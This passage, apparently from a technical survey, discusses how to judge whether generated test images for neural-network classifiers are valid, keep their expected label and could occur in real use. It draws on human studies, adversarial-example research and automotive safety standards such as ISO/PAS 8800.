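Maryam and colleagues ran a similar survey with 364 people, but divided the number of valid images by all the misclassified images, so each disagreement lowers the rate. This method would give Sinvad rates of 96% on MNIST, 67% on SVHN and 30% on ImageNet, instead of 100%, 90% and 60%. Their own generator, based on a variational autoencoder, scored 39% on SVHN when it made larger changes. That is 28 percentage points below Sinvad's recalculated 67%, but comparing it with the published 90% would widen the gap to 51 points.

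The rates also apply only to images that the network misclassified, and those may be harder for people too. *DILLEMA* (2025) presents a generator that edits images with language models and diffusion models. In a random sample of 300 edited images, people found one that no longer matched its original label. Among the images that the network misclassified, they considered 82.7% valid. A search for failures can therefore turn up a much higher proportion of invalid images than the generator produces overall.

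The answer options may have affected the ImageNet results. Unlike Zhou and Firestone's participants, people in Riccio and Tonella's survey could say that they saw no object. But they still saw "pizza" among the options, so they knew what to look for. The only other class listed was the network's wrong answer, which may have been an implausible alternative. If the question had been open, some people who chose "pizza" might not have known what the picture showed. Maryam and colleagues offered a longer list, with the expected class and the eight classes that the network predicted most often, but any list gives hints.

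The answer "another real-world object" causes a different problem because it covers both valid and invalid images. People would choose it for an image they see as a bagel, which is valid because "bagel" is one of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and for one they see as a giraffe, which is invalid because ImageNet has no giraffe class. A follow-up question asking people to name the object would distinguish the two cases.

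### Validity relative to an original

Many generators start from an image that people can already recognise, so a tester can ask whether the alteration is acceptable instead of what the altered image shows. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) builds on this by requiring that a change to an image should not affect the network's decision if it does not affect a person's.

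They measure the size of a change with visual information fidelity (VIF), a formula that estimates how much of the original's visual quality remains. A VIF of 1 means that the altered image is as good as the original. For an original s and an altered image x, the visual change is

Δ_v(s, x) = 1 − VIF(s, x),

or 0 if people cannot see the change or if it improves the image. The scale makes different alterations comparable. Brightening a dark photograph can make an object easier to see, while brightening a pale one by the same amount can hide it.

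Hu and colleagues ran experiments with about 2,000 people to find out how much change people tolerate. Each image appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a burst of visual noise, and the participant then answered "car" or "not car". The researchers tested eight alterations of ImageNet photographs, including frost, blur and lower contrast, with 1,000 pairs of original and altered images for each. Five people judged each image, and nobody saw two versions of the same one. The researchers then grouped the pairs by Δ_v and looked for the point at which people became significantly less accurate than on the originals.

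For frost, that point was 0.84 on ImageNet but 0.61 on CIFAR-10. For JPEG compression, it was 0.94 on ImageNet and 0.60 on CIFAR-10. CIFAR-10 images are small and already look blurry, so people can tolerate less further damage. A tester with a new kind of image would have to repeat the experiment.

Hu and colleagues also looked for the point at which people's answers began to differ from their answers for the original images, whether or not those were correct. For contrast changes on ImageNet, this happened at 0.28, while accuracy did not fall significantly until 0.77. Between these values, people changed their answers more often but did not make significantly more mistakes overall. How much change a tester can allow therefore depends on whether people should stay correct or give the same answer as before.

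Both thresholds describe averages over many images, so an image just inside the limit can still be unreadable if the alteration covers the part that made it recognisable.

### HiL-TV

Ghobari and colleagues judge each pair of original and altered images separately, and consider a pair valid if the altered image is a legitimate modification of the original. Their tool, HiL-TV, combines 13 measures of how two images differ. Some, such as VIF and the mean squared error, compare pixels, and others compare the features that a pretrained network extracts from each image.

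People first label some of the pairs, and the tool trains a small classifier to predict validity from the 13 numbers. The classifier then labels the other pairs, and the tool keeps every label whose confidence reaches a chosen level α. A person labels a random batch of the remaining pairs. The tool retrains the classifier on all the labels so far, including those it kept from the classifier, and repeats the process until every pair has a label. This is a form of active learning, in which people label cases where the model's confidence is low.

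Ghobari and colleagues tested HiL-TV on two datasets. They made the first from 847 photographs of power-line equipment, to which the company had added fog, rain and snow. The labellers had to reject an altered image if important parts of the equipment were missing, if it contained objects that weren't in the original, or if it was badly distorted or had extreme colours or unnatural lighting. The researchers discarded about 13% of the images because the two labellers disagreed, which removed borderline cases here too. Of the 6,493 pairs that remained, 54% were valid. The second dataset consisted of 1,574 CIFAR-10 pairs from Hu and colleagues' experiment. Ghobari and colleagues called a pair valid if most people gave the same answer, "car" or "not car", for the altered image as for the original.

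HiL-TV averaged 97% accuracy over both datasets in trials where people labelled a quarter, half or three quarters of the pairs. This was on average at least 12.9% better than two older methods, which each use a single measure and do not ask people for further labels.

People had to label 43% of the power-line pairs and 82% of the CIFAR-10 pairs to reach 99% accuracy, counting the human labels as correct. The classifier decided the remaining 18% of the CIFAR-10 pairs and got about one in 18 of them wrong.

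No single measure worked well on both datasets. The similarity between the two images' network features correlated with validity at 0.78 for the power-line images but only 0.01 for CIFAR-10. For VIF, the correlations were 0.70 and 0.15. Ghobari and colleagues suggest that the power-line results are stronger because those images have a much higher resolution. The definition of "valid" also differs between the two datasets, which could explain part of the gap.

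### When the absolute and relative versions disagree

Riccio and Tonella's definition is absolute, because it can be applied to an image on its own. The relative version requires an original image for comparison, and the same image can be valid under one definition and invalid under the other.

A 5 that has become a neat 6 is a recognisable digit but not an acceptable version of a 5. This happens often. Most of Sinvad's recognisable SVHN images no longer showed the seed's digit. Similarly, a photograph in which a cracked insulator has become whole may be clear, but the company's experts would reject it as an alteration of the original.

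An acceptable change can still produce a semantically invalid input if the original was already unreadable. For example, if a house number is too blurred to read and a generator adds noise that nobody can see, Δ_v is 0 and the change is acceptable, but people cannot name the digit in either version.

The two versions can also differ on how realistic an input must be. A bright green dog is still recognisable as a dog, so it is valid under Riccio and Tonella's definition. The labelling rules for the power-line images would reject a colour change that extreme.

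With the "car or not car" task, even an unrecognisable image can count as valid. If frost covers a photograph of a ship so thickly that only white remains, people will probably answer "not car", as they did for the original. The pair would then meet Ghobari and colleagues' rule for CIFAR-10, although someone choosing from all ten CIFAR-10 classes, including "ship", could not say what the picture showed.

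## Label preservation: is the expected answer still correct?

The generator Sinvad altered an image of a house number 5 until the network under test no longer classified it as a 5. Riccio and Tonella showed the altered image to people, who read it as a 1. The image is semantically valid, but the test still carried the seed's label, 5. If the network also classified the image as a 1, the test marked a correct answer as wrong.

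### What a report can mean when the label has changed

If a generator alters a picture of a 5 and people no longer see a 5 in it, a reported failure can mean three different things.

Modifying an image of a 5 to generate a test input may turn it into a clear 6. If the expected label is still 5, the test fails even though the network correctly classifies the image as a 6, and a developer who investigates the failure will find nothing to fix.

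The network may instead call the 6 an 8, which is still a true failure. Riccio and Tonella count a true misclassification only where the label survived, so their count leaves such cases out. The full number of true failures among the reports is

N(h(x) = y) + N(h(x) is a class other than y, and f(x) ≠ h(x)),

where N counts the reported failures that meet the condition. Label preservation gives only the first term, so it sets a lower bound. The second term needs little extra work once people have named the digit, because the tester only has to compare their answer with the network's.

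The picture may also be ambiguous, so that half of its viewers see a 5 and half see a 6. Then h(x) has no single value. An answer of 8 would still be wrong, but whether 6 is a mistake depends on whom the tester asks.

A changed label can also hide a failure, since the generator reports nothing if the network goes on answering 5.

### Valid images that lost their label

Every image in Riccio and Tonella's survey was meant to show a 5 or a pizza, so they could check whether people chose the intended class. The table gives the percentage of valid images that kept their label. The counts in brackets follow from these percentages and the number of images that both viewers accepted as valid.

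| Generator | MNIST | SVHN | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 92 (69 of 75) | 79 (41 of 52) | 94 (17 of 18) |
| DLFuzz | 99 (98 of 99) | 50 (35 of 70) | 95 (19 of 20) |
| Sinvad | 58 (56 of 96) | 9 (6 of 67) | 83 (5 of 6) |
| Feature Perturbations | 54 (50 of 93) | 46 (28 of 61) | 100 (20 of 20) |
| DeepJanus | 93 (89 of 96) | 9 (4 of 46) | not run |

On SVHN, 90% of Sinvad's images were valid but only 9% of those still showed a 5. Out of 100 reported failures, people confirmed about 6 as misclassified 5s. The average across the five generators on SVHN was 38%.

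Sinvad's low rate is less surprising given how it searches. In *Deceiving Humans and Machines Alike*, Kang, Feldt and Yoo (2024) describe a version that looks for images the network classifies differently from the seed, preferring those whose latent codes are closest to the seed's. They argue that a search through raw pixels can fool a network without changing what people see, but a search confined to realistic images can fool it only with images that also confuse people. If they are right, the seed's label would become less reliable as a better autoencoder made the images more realistic.

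Another explanation, from Riccio and Tonella, is that Sinvad doesn't keep the values inside its generative model within the range seen during training. Feature Perturbations does, and it preserved far more labels on SVHN. But it preserved slightly fewer than Sinvad on MNIST, so the limit on values can't be the whole explanation.

DLFuzz's 50% on SVHN is harder to explain, because its faint noise seems unlikely to have turned half of the 5s into other digits. If some of the original photographs were too blurred to read, their labels were in doubt before DLFuzz added any noise.

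### Three generative models with the same search

Riccio and Tonella's generators differ in both search method and image representation, so the table can't separate the two effects. Maryam and colleagues used one search method with three kinds of generative model: variational autoencoders, diffusion models and generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network learns to make images that a second network cannot tell from real ones. The five tasks were MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10, and the ImageNet classes "teddy bear" and "pizza".

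For each task, each model produced 100 seeds, and the researchers dropped those that the classifier did not assign to the expected class y. The search then made 25 variants of each remaining seed's latent code and scored the resulting images by

fitness(x) = σ_y(x) − max_{k≠y} σ_k(x),

where σ_k(x) is the classifier's output for class k. It kept the ten variants with the lowest scores, combined pairs of them, added random noise and repeated the process. It stopped as soon as a score fell below 0, which means that the classifier preferred another class, or after 250 rounds. The researchers ran everything with a small and a large starting step for the noise, the large one being ten times the small one.

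The formula does not take into account which digit people see, so turning a 5 into a 6 lowers the score just as well as finding a 5 that the classifier misreads.

Two of the study's 364 participants judged each misclassified image. Each cell below gives the number of reported failures, how many of those were valid, and how many of the valid ones kept their label.

| Task | Step | Autoencoder | GAN | Diffusion model |
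|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | small | 4 / 2 / 2 | 8 / 6 / 5 | 44 / 20 / 6 |
| MNIST | large | 99 / 73 / 36 | 96 / 67 / 42 | 87 / 35 / 12 |
| SVHN | small | 33 / 17 / 7 | 36 / 11 / 5 | 66 / 26 / 15 |
| SVHN | large | 66 / 26 / 8 | 83 / 30 / 15 | 95 / 22 / 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | small | 32 / 17 / 5 | 46 / 21 / 4 | 78 / 47 / 29 |
| CIFAR-10 | large | 39 / 12 / 4 | 69 / 22 / 5 | 87 / 54 / 37 |
| Teddy bear | small | 14 / 11 / 9 | 85 / 63 / 23 | 86 / 79 / 39 |
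| Teddy bear | large | 14 / 14 / 9 | 85 / 71 / 23 | 87 / 82 / 46 |
| Pizza | small | 25 / 23 / 21 | 87 / 77 / 36 | 71 / 70 / 65 |
| Pizza | large | 25 / 20 / 15 | 99 / 86 / 44 | 73 / 73 / 63 |

With large steps on MNIST, the diffusion model produced 87 reported failures, of which 35 were valid and 12 kept their label, a yield of 14%. On "pizza", it produced 73, all of them valid, and 63 kept their label, a yield of 86%. A generator's yield on one task is therefore a poor predictor of its yield on another.

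Across all rows, 634 of the 1,819 reported failures (35%) were valid and kept their label. Comparing generators by their number of reported failures can also be misleading. With small steps on MNIST, the diffusion model had 44 reported failures and the GAN had only 8, but people confirmed 6 for the diffusion model and 5 for the GAN.

Maryam and colleagues found no clear evidence that larger steps harm label preservation across all the models, but the effect varied a lot. For the diffusion model, confirmed failures fell from 15 out of 66 to 4 out of 95 on SVHN but rose from 29 out of 78 to 37 out of 87 on CIFAR-10.

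Some of the lost labels may never have been correct. The autoencoder's seeds are encoded test images with known labels. For the other two models, the label is the class or text prompt the researchers supplied, and the only check described is that the classifier's prediction matched it. If a diffusion model prompted for a 1 produces something like a 7, and the classifier labels it a 1, the search starts with the wrong expected answer.

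The validity percentages from the two studies are not directly comparable, because only Riccio and Tonella leave out the images on which viewers disagreed. Dividing the confirmed failures by all reported ones removes this difference. The result is 6% on SVHN and 56% on MNIST for Sinvad, and 12% and 36% for the autoencoder with large steps. The studies also tested different classifiers, so these results don't show which search is better.

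A newer generator seems to preserve labels more often. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (Weissl, Riccio and colleagues, 2026) presents HyNeA, which trains a small extra network to steer a diffusion model. Its search rewards images that the classifier gets wrong but penalises pixel changes from the initial image. People judged whether ImageNet pictures still contained the expected object, and could answer "unsure". HyNeA preserved the label in 79% of cases, compared with 46% for Maryam and colleagues' diffusion generator and 29% for Mimicry, which mixes the latent codes of two classes.

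The study had only 20 usable respondents, and their agreement was no more than fair. The 46% is based on four pictures of pizzas and teddy bears, but in Maryam and colleagues' own survey the yield for those two classes was about 67%. HyNeA's lead over Mimicry is better supported, with 20 pictures for each.

### Why a small change can alter the label

Riccio and Tonella suggest that generators that alter pixels should stop once an image is a certain distance from its seed. This would prevent some bad tests, such as DeepXplore's nearly white digits, but it would not guarantee that the label is still correct.

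Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, turned an MNIST 3 into a 5 by changing only 20 of its 784 pixels. A network trained to ignore changes of that size calls both pictures a 3. In an ordinary adversarial example, a small change alters the network's answer but not the correct one. Here the correct answer changes and the network's stays the same. Tramèr and colleagues call this an invariance-based adversarial example, building on earlier work by Jacobsen and colleagues (2019). For a correctly classified seed s, it is an input x such that

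f(x) = f(s), h(x) ≠ h(s), h(x) is a class, and ‖x − s‖ ≤ ε.

Their program made such images by taking digits of other classes, rotating and shifting them slightly, and choosing the one closest to the seed. When the goal was to change as few pixels as possible, it also grouped the differing pixels into clusters and copied only some of the clusters into the seed. Forty people then labelled the results, mixed with ordinary digits. The researchers counted a label as changed if at least 70% of the viewers agreed on a new digit.

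The label changed for 55 of the 100 images made by altering only a few pixels. When every pixel could change by up to 0.3, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), 21% of images changed label. With a limit of 0.4, 37% did. When one of the researchers edited digits by hand within the 0.4 limit, 88% changed label. Carelessness can't explain these changes, since the viewers all agreed on 98 of the 100 unaltered digits.

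The results also show that inherited labels can overstate a network's accuracy. Tramèr and colleagues tested a network proven to give at least 87% of the MNIST test images their original label after any change within the 0.4 limit. On the 100 images the program made within that limit, the network gave the seed's label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the hand-edited images, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but it assumes that the original label is still right after the change.

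A tighter limit would help. For a seed s with label y, let

ε*(s) = min{‖Δ‖ : h(s + Δ) is a class other than y}.

A change smaller than ε*(s) cannot turn the seed into another class, although it might make the seed unrecognisable. But ε* differs from seed to seed, and finding it requires human judgement. A single limit small enough for every seed would reject many harmless changes. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in an ImageNet image with a pineapple, then made random noise that had the same total size but was invisible to people. Any limit on total size that allows the noise therefore also allows the pineapple.

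An ideal measure of distance would put every image closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing such a measure is as hard as classifying perfectly. With the measure and one labelled example of each class, a program could do the task that the network was trained for, without error, by giving each new image the label of the nearest example.

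Practical filters give uneven results. In *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026) required each altered image to stay close to its starting image in pixel distance and in structural similarity, a score that compares brightness, contrast and local patterns. With the same limits for every dataset, people accepted 11 of 25 images as plausible members of their class on MNIST, 13 of 25 on CIFAR-10 and 23 of 25 on FashionMNIST.

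Changing the generator made a large difference even though the filter stayed the same. Merabishvili and colleagues moved each latent code w towards the average code w̄ by the formula

w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄).

With ψ = 0.6, people accepted 20 of 25 MNIST images. The samples are small, but they give no reason to think that passing the filter guarantees that the expected label is still correct.

Another option is to compare the features that a pretrained network extracts from the seed and the generated image. *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (Duan, Dwyer and Yang, 2026) does this for LATTE, a generator that moves a seed's latent code up to halfway towards an example of another class. On a scale where 0 means that the features point in the same direction, LATTE's MNIST images averaged 0.11 from their seeds, compared with 0.13 for Sinvad and 0.16 for Mimicry. LATTE's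 images were closest to their seeds on average, but these figures don't show how far an image can move before people start to read it as a different digit.

When Duan and colleagues test a single network, they count every changed prediction as a failure, and they report nearly 3,000 failures for each of two MNIST classifiers. They reasonably describe these as signs of an unstable decision rather than definite errors, so a developer can't learn from the count how many mistakes the network made.

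### Ambiguous inputs

Some generators produce ambiguous images on purpose. Kang and colleagues asked people to rate how much each image resembled two classes, from 1 to 5, and calculated

confusion score = 5 − |target score − source score|,

where the source is the seed's class and the target is the other class at the network's decision boundary. Sinvad's images scored higher than those from two methods that alter pixels directly, on both digits and letters. The difference from the closer of the two was small to medium.

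An image can score high without looking like either class. An image rated 1 for each class scores 5, the same as one rated 5 for each. Kang and colleagues note that the score doesn't directly measure semantic validity. Keeping the two ratings separate would distinguish a good hybrid of the digits 5 and 6 from a scrawl.

For an ambiguous image, a tester can replace the single label h(x) with a distribution, where q_k(x) is the share of competent people who would assign x to class k. The tester could treat the label y as preserved if q_y(x) is at least 70%, the level of agreement that Tramèr and colleagues required. If no class reaches 70%, the tester could accept any answer that a substantial share of people give. For an image that 60% of people read as a 5 and 40% as a 6, both answers would pass and an answer of 8 would fail.

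Comparing the network's whole output with q gives a finer test. One measure is

½ Σ_k |σ_k(x) − q_k(x)|,

which is 0 if the two distributions match and 1 if they don't overlap. Suppose that one network gives the same image 99% for 5 and 1% for 6, while another gives 45% for 5 and 55% for 6. The first scores 0.39 and the second 0.15. A test with the single label 5 would pass the first network and fail the second, even though the second better reflects how people see the picture. Whether it should do so depends on the system. A bank might prefer a digit reader that sends such a deposit slip to a clerk.

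Two viewers are too few to estimate q reliably. If the true share q is 60%, an estimate from two people has a standard error of about 35 percentage points. With 30 people, roughly the number who rated each altered image in Kang and colleagues' study, the standard error falls to about 9 points.

Comparing two networks' answers, as DeepXplore does, doesn't require the seed's label. Duan and colleagues recommend this method when the correct label is unavailable or ambiguous. It works when the label is unavailable, as long as the picture has a single correct one. But if the picture is a hybrid of a 5 and a 6, one network can answer 5 and the other 6 without either making a clear mistake.

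### Outputs that are not classes

A network that steers a car outputs an angle, and good drivers may choose slightly different angles in the same situation. Riccio and Tonella suggest extending their method to such tasks by counting an output as a failure only if its error exceeds a threshold. Label preservation then needs a tolerance too, because altering the input can shift the correct angle slightly.

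Let g(x) be the correct angle for x, y = g(s) the correct angle for the seed, and τ the largest acceptable error. A generator that uses the seed's angle reports a failure if |f(x) − y| > τ, but the network has truly failed only if |f(x) − g(x)| > τ. Suppose that the alteration moves the correct angle by at most δ. Then

|f(x) − g(x)| ≥ |f(x) − y| − δ,

so every output more than τ + δ away from the seed's angle is a true failure. If δ is no larger than τ, every output within τ − δ of it is acceptable. Between those two limits, the seed's angle can't settle the matter.

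For example, suppose the seed's angle is 10°, the acceptable error is 3°, and the alteration can shift the correct angle by at most 2°. If the network outputs 14°, the generator reports a failure because the difference is 4°. But if the alteration has moved the correct angle to 12°, the network is only 2° off. The tester can be sure of a failure only when the output is more than 5° from the seed's angle.

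This works only if the tester can bound δ. Fog might leave the correct steering angle almost unchanged, but a generator that bends the road changes that angle by design. The tester should then calculate a new angle from the altered road, or run a simulation and check whether the car stays in its lane.

Some scenes also have several separate ranges of correct answers. If a car can pass an obstacle on either side, steering left and steering right may both be safe, while the average of the two steers the car into the obstacle. A test that allows a tolerance around a single expected angle would reject one of the safe choices, unless the tolerance is wide enough to include both, in which case the test would also accept the angle that causes a collision.

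## Operational relevance: could the input occur in use?

A generated image of a clear 5 in marker-width strokes can have the correct label and still be useless for testing a bank's system if the bank's customers write with a fine pen at the counter. The tester can't tell this from the image or the training data, and has to know which pen customers write with at the counter and which scanner the bank uses.

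Testers need to distinguish the operational design domain, which is a set of conditions, from the operational profile, which describes how often conditions and inputs occur. A condition is either in the domain or not, but its frequency is a matter of degree. Testers also need to consider separately whether the sensor could physically deliver the generated input's exact pixels to the network.

Heavy snow can be in a system's domain and still be rare. If a bank customer fills in a slip with their own marker pen, the scanner can record it clearly, even though the bank designed its reader only for the pens at the counter. A program that adds snow to a photograph can produce an image that no camera would record, even when snow is in the domain.

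Let w_c be the share of use that takes place under condition c, counting every condition the system meets, and let p(x | c) be the probability that the sensor delivers the input x under that condition. The operational profile is then

O(x) = Σ_c w_c · p(x | c).

An input x is operationally relevant if p(x | c) is above zero for some c in the domain C. With sensor noise, this literal definition excludes almost nothing, and the same is true of requiring an input to lie in the support of the training distribution. In practice, a tester has to decide how improbable an input must be before it no longer matters.

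### What the standards cover

The vocabulary comes mainly from automated driving. The usual reference for "operational design domain" is SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (J3016, 2021), which defines terms but sets no requirements for test data. ISO's *Road Vehicles* (ISO 34503, 2023) goes further by specifying how to describe a domain using a hierarchy of static and dynamic attributes, though it does not cover test procedures for those attributes.

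ISO 34503 also separates the design domain from the target operational domain, the real-world conditions that the system may meet. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems*, note that the target domain is often broader in practice. The marker pen is in the bank's target domain but not its design domain.

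ISO 21448, whose current edition dates from 2022, covers hazards that come from limited performance or an incomplete specification rather than from a malfunction. One example is a network that runs as built but misses a stop sign in falling snow. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2024), known as ISO/PAS 8800, extends this standard and the older one on malfunctions to AI in road vehicles. It lists representativeness as one property of datasets, which Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues quote as requiring the distribution of the data to correspond to the environment and to be free of biases.

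ISO/PAS 8800 does not set detailed requirements for what makes the remaining risk acceptable. ISO explains in the introduction that the applications are too varied and the technology changes too fast. Developers therefore have to argue that the remaining risk in their own system is acceptable, and if some of their evidence is synthetic, the argument has to cover that evidence too. SAE International's *Verification and Validation of AI/ML-Based Systems in Ground Vehicles* (2026) is newer but contains no mandatory requirements.

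*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), a worked example from the British standards body BSI, illustrates this for generated images. Its subject is a road sign detector for vehicles in the United Kingdom. Hawkins defines the detector's "semantic" input space as the operational design domain, and its "syntactic" input space as a description of the data the sensor sends, such as the size and resolution of the images. The safety requirements deal separately with frequency. The engineers start from a permissible number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles, then use the number of signs a vehicle is expected to encounter over that distance to work out how reliably it must detect each one.

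The example starts with about 52,000 images from German roads, in 43 classes. Hawkins removes the signs that do not apply in the UK and requires samples of every viable combination of six features:

| Feature | Levels |
|---|---|
| Rain | none, low, medium, high |
| Fog | none, low, medium, high |
| Angle of glare | none, 0, 30, 60 |
| Ambient light | normal, bright, dark |
| Part of the sign hidden | none, 10%, 50% |
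| Damage to the sign | none, minor, severe |

That makes 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations, counting the impossible ones. One image of each combination for each of the 43 classes would require more than 74,000 images, more than the whole collection contains. There were also too few real photographs of heavy rain. Hawkins fills the gaps with synthetic images, using simple mathematical models for fog and generative AI for glare and rain. Hawkins has people check a random sample of the AI-generated images for relevance and accuracy. The final verification set also includes synthetic images, for cases such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light.

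The fog test shows how hard it is to match an altered image to real road conditions. The detector is supposed to be at least as good in fog as a competent human driver. Hawkins tests this by adding haze to the images, and the detector reaches the required score up to a haze level of 0.5. But that level is a setting in an image program, so a tester can't say whether it corresponds to a light mist or to the thickest fog in the domain until someone finds out how real fog affects this camera's images.

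### Korean photographs and Canadian snow

The power-line photographs that Ghobari and colleagues used for their validator come from SmartInside AI, a company with this problem. It trained its defect detector partly on pictures of utility poles in South Korea, but it has clients in other climates and tests the detector for a new environment before deploying it there. To imitate Canadian weather, the company used an image-editing diffusion model to make nine new versions of each photograph, with rain, fog or snow at light, moderate or heavy intensity.

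If the Korean photographs contain little heavy snow, the snowy versions are unlikely under the training distribution, and a distributional validator that worked as intended would reject many of them. The Canadian client needs those tests most, because it has to decide whether to install the detector in a place where it snows. It would not help the client to dismiss failures on these tests as uninformative because the images are far from the training data.

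The edited photographs still show Korean poles and fittings, now in Canadian weather. If Canadian equipment looks different, that combination may not exist anywhere, and the images would test the effect of snow but not the effect of unfamiliar insulators. Hawkins's detector has a milder form of the same weakness, because a German street still differs from a British one after its German signs are removed.

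Ghobari and colleagues show two snowy images that they consider invalid for quite different reasons. In one, the program has added snowflakes in a way that makes no sense. We can learn something about the editing program from a failure on this image, but not about how the network would perform in a Canadian winter.

The other is a white-out, where the snow hides so much that even experts could not see a defect. White-outs happen in real weather, but how often the detector would receive such a picture depends on how it is taken. The company's images come from fixed cameras, drones and people on the ground. A fixed camera keeps recording through the snow, while a technician would probably wait for it to stop.

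It makes sense to reject the white-out as a test of defect detection, because no expert could tell from the picture whether there is a defect. This means h(x) is "none", so no answer from the network can count as a true failure. The test should instead expect the system to abstain and ask for another picture, because if it reports "no defect" for a blank white photograph, someone may leave a cracked insulator in place.

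In Hawkins's design, a stage in front of the network can reject images that are too dark or too noisy, and a rejection can put the vehicle into a safe state. A similar stage for power lines would need tests with white-outs, which it should reject, and with lighter snow, which it should let through. If the tests included only white-outs, a stage that rejected every snowy picture would pass even though it would be useless in winter.

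### Weighting failures by how often they occur

Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, define a network's error as the probability of a wrong answer on an input drawn from the operational profile. In the notation used here, it is

Σ_x O(x) · 1[f(x) ≠ h(x)],

where the bracket counts 1 if the network is wrong and 0 if it is right. They point out that this equals a measure in the general safety standard IEC 61508, the probability that a system fails on a random demand. Grouping the inputs by condition turns it into a sum that a tester can calculate:

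overall failure rate = Σ_c w_c · r_c,

where r_c is the failure rate under condition c.

Suppose that the weather is ordinary 99% of the time and the detector fails on 0.1% of those pictures, while it snows 1% of the time and the detector fails on 20%. The overall rate is

0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 20% = 0.099% + 0.2% = 0.299%.

Only 1% of the pictures show snow, but they account for two thirds of the failures. For a client with snow 5% of the time, the same detector would have a failure rate of 1.095%, nearly four times as high, and more than nine tenths of the failures would come from snow.

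Abstaining also changes the overall failure rate. Out of 10,000 pictures at the first site, about 30 lead to failures, 20 of them in snow. If 15 of those 20 are white-outs that the system gets wrong, and it learns to abstain on them instead, the overall rate falls from 0.299% to 0.149%. The client then has to retake those 15 pictures, and more if the system also abstains on pictures it would have got right.

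A tester should oversample the rare condition to measure r_c. A random sample of 1,000 pictures from the first site would contain about ten with snow, so the 20% would have a standard error of about 13 percentage points. With 500 snowy pictures, the standard error is below 2 points. The tester then applies the weights.

The snowy pictures must be typical of snow, however, so pictures found by searching for failures can't be counted. A generator that alters each image until the network fails has a failure rate near 100% by design, whatever the weather. SmartInside AI's edits avoid this problem because the company applied the same nine to every photograph, regardless of the detector's output. The edited pictures still need their own weights, because the company made as many heavy-snow versions as light-snow ones, and real winters may not have that balance. If a validator then rejects mainly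 heavy-snow pictures, the remaining ones will make the detector look better than it is.

The sum also counts a missed crack and a false alarm equally, so a client who cares more about missed cracks has to weight each term by how serious the failure is.

### When the frequencies are uncertain

A company that has not yet deployed its system knows little about w_c. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues estimate the frequencies from a limited number of observations together with a prior guess, and allow for doubt about how much weight the guess deserves. With n observations, m_c of them under condition c, the estimate is

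(n₀ · y_c + m_c) / (n₀ + n),

where y_c is the guessed frequency and n₀ is the number of observations that the guess is worth.

For example, a client has 100 photographs from the new site, one of which shows snow, and an engineer guesses that the true share is 5%. If the guess is given the weight of 10 to 100 observations, the estimated share is between 1.4% and 3%. With the failure rates above, the overall failure rate is between 0.37% and 0.70%. More photographs would narrow the range. But the formula treats the observations as independent, and 100 photographs from a single week in January are not independent.

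Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues use the estimated frequencies to judge whether a set of test scenarios is representative. They divide the operating conditions into categories, such as adverse weather on a city road at night in heavy traffic, and compare the shares:

D = ½ Σ_c |π_c − w_c|,

where π_c is the share of condition c in the test set. D runs from 0, for a perfect match, to 1. They include only conditions that lie in both the design domain and the target domain.

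This measure applies to a whole test set and uses only the category of each picture, so it doesn't measure whether the pictures are realistic. A set with 50% snow, tested for a site with 1%, has D = 0.49 even if every picture is realistic, and it is a good set for measuring failures in snow. D would be 0 for a set with the right share of snow, even if the snowflakes made no sense.

### Training data as a stand-in for the profile

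Several testing methods use the training data to decide which inputs matter in use. Berend (2021), in *Distribution Awareness for AI System Testing*, treats errors as irrelevant to the network's task if the inputs follow a different distribution from the training data. The method scores each test image for unfamiliarity and filters out those above the 99th percentile of scores on familiar data. With one way of guiding the search for test images, this removed 55% of the errors on CIFAR-10 and 13% on MNIST.

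Berend supports the filter with a retraining experiment. A network retrained on familiar errors was 10% more accurate on a separate set of errors than one retrained on a random selection. Retraining only on unfamiliar errors reduced accuracy by 55% on average. These results are a reason to choose retraining data carefully, but they cannot show that the filtered images would never occur in use. The threshold is set to reject about 1% of familiar images. If those were the snowy 1% in the example above, the filter would discard the source of two thirds of the failures.

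Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Hierarchical Distribution-Aware Testing of Deep Learning*, use weights instead of a cut-off. Their complaint is that testers spend much of their effort on adversarial examples that the system would hardly ever meet. They define a network's global robustness as

R = Σ_η p(η) · R(η),

where η is a small neighbourhood of similar images around a seed, p(η) is the probability that an input falls in it, and R(η) is the probability that the network gives an input from that neighbourhood the seed's label. This has the same form as the reliability sum, with neighbourhoods in place of weather. A neighbourhood that receives 1% of inputs and has a robustness of 90% contributes as much to the failures as one that receives 0.1% of inputs and has a robustness of zero.

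Calculating R exactly would mean testing a huge number of neighbourhoods, so the "hierarchical" part of Huang and colleagues' method concentrates on the ones likely to matter. They first use a generative model to estimate how common each seed's features are, and prefer seeds that are both common and likely to have fragile neighbours. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly mixes and mutates candidate images, then searches for failures near each seed. It alternates between two goals so that the alterations it finds are also hard to see. Huang and colleagues report that the failures they find are less perceptible than those found by methods that ignore the distribution or consider only one level of it, and that repairing them makes the network more robust overall.

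The weak point is p(η), which the method estimates from the training data. This is reasonable for a digit reader trained on slips from the same bank. But for the detector trained in Korea, the method would give Canadian snow a low weight and rarely choose a snowy seed. The definition allows any distribution, so a tester with even a rough forecast of the client's weather could use that instead of the training data.

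### Failures that come from the simulator

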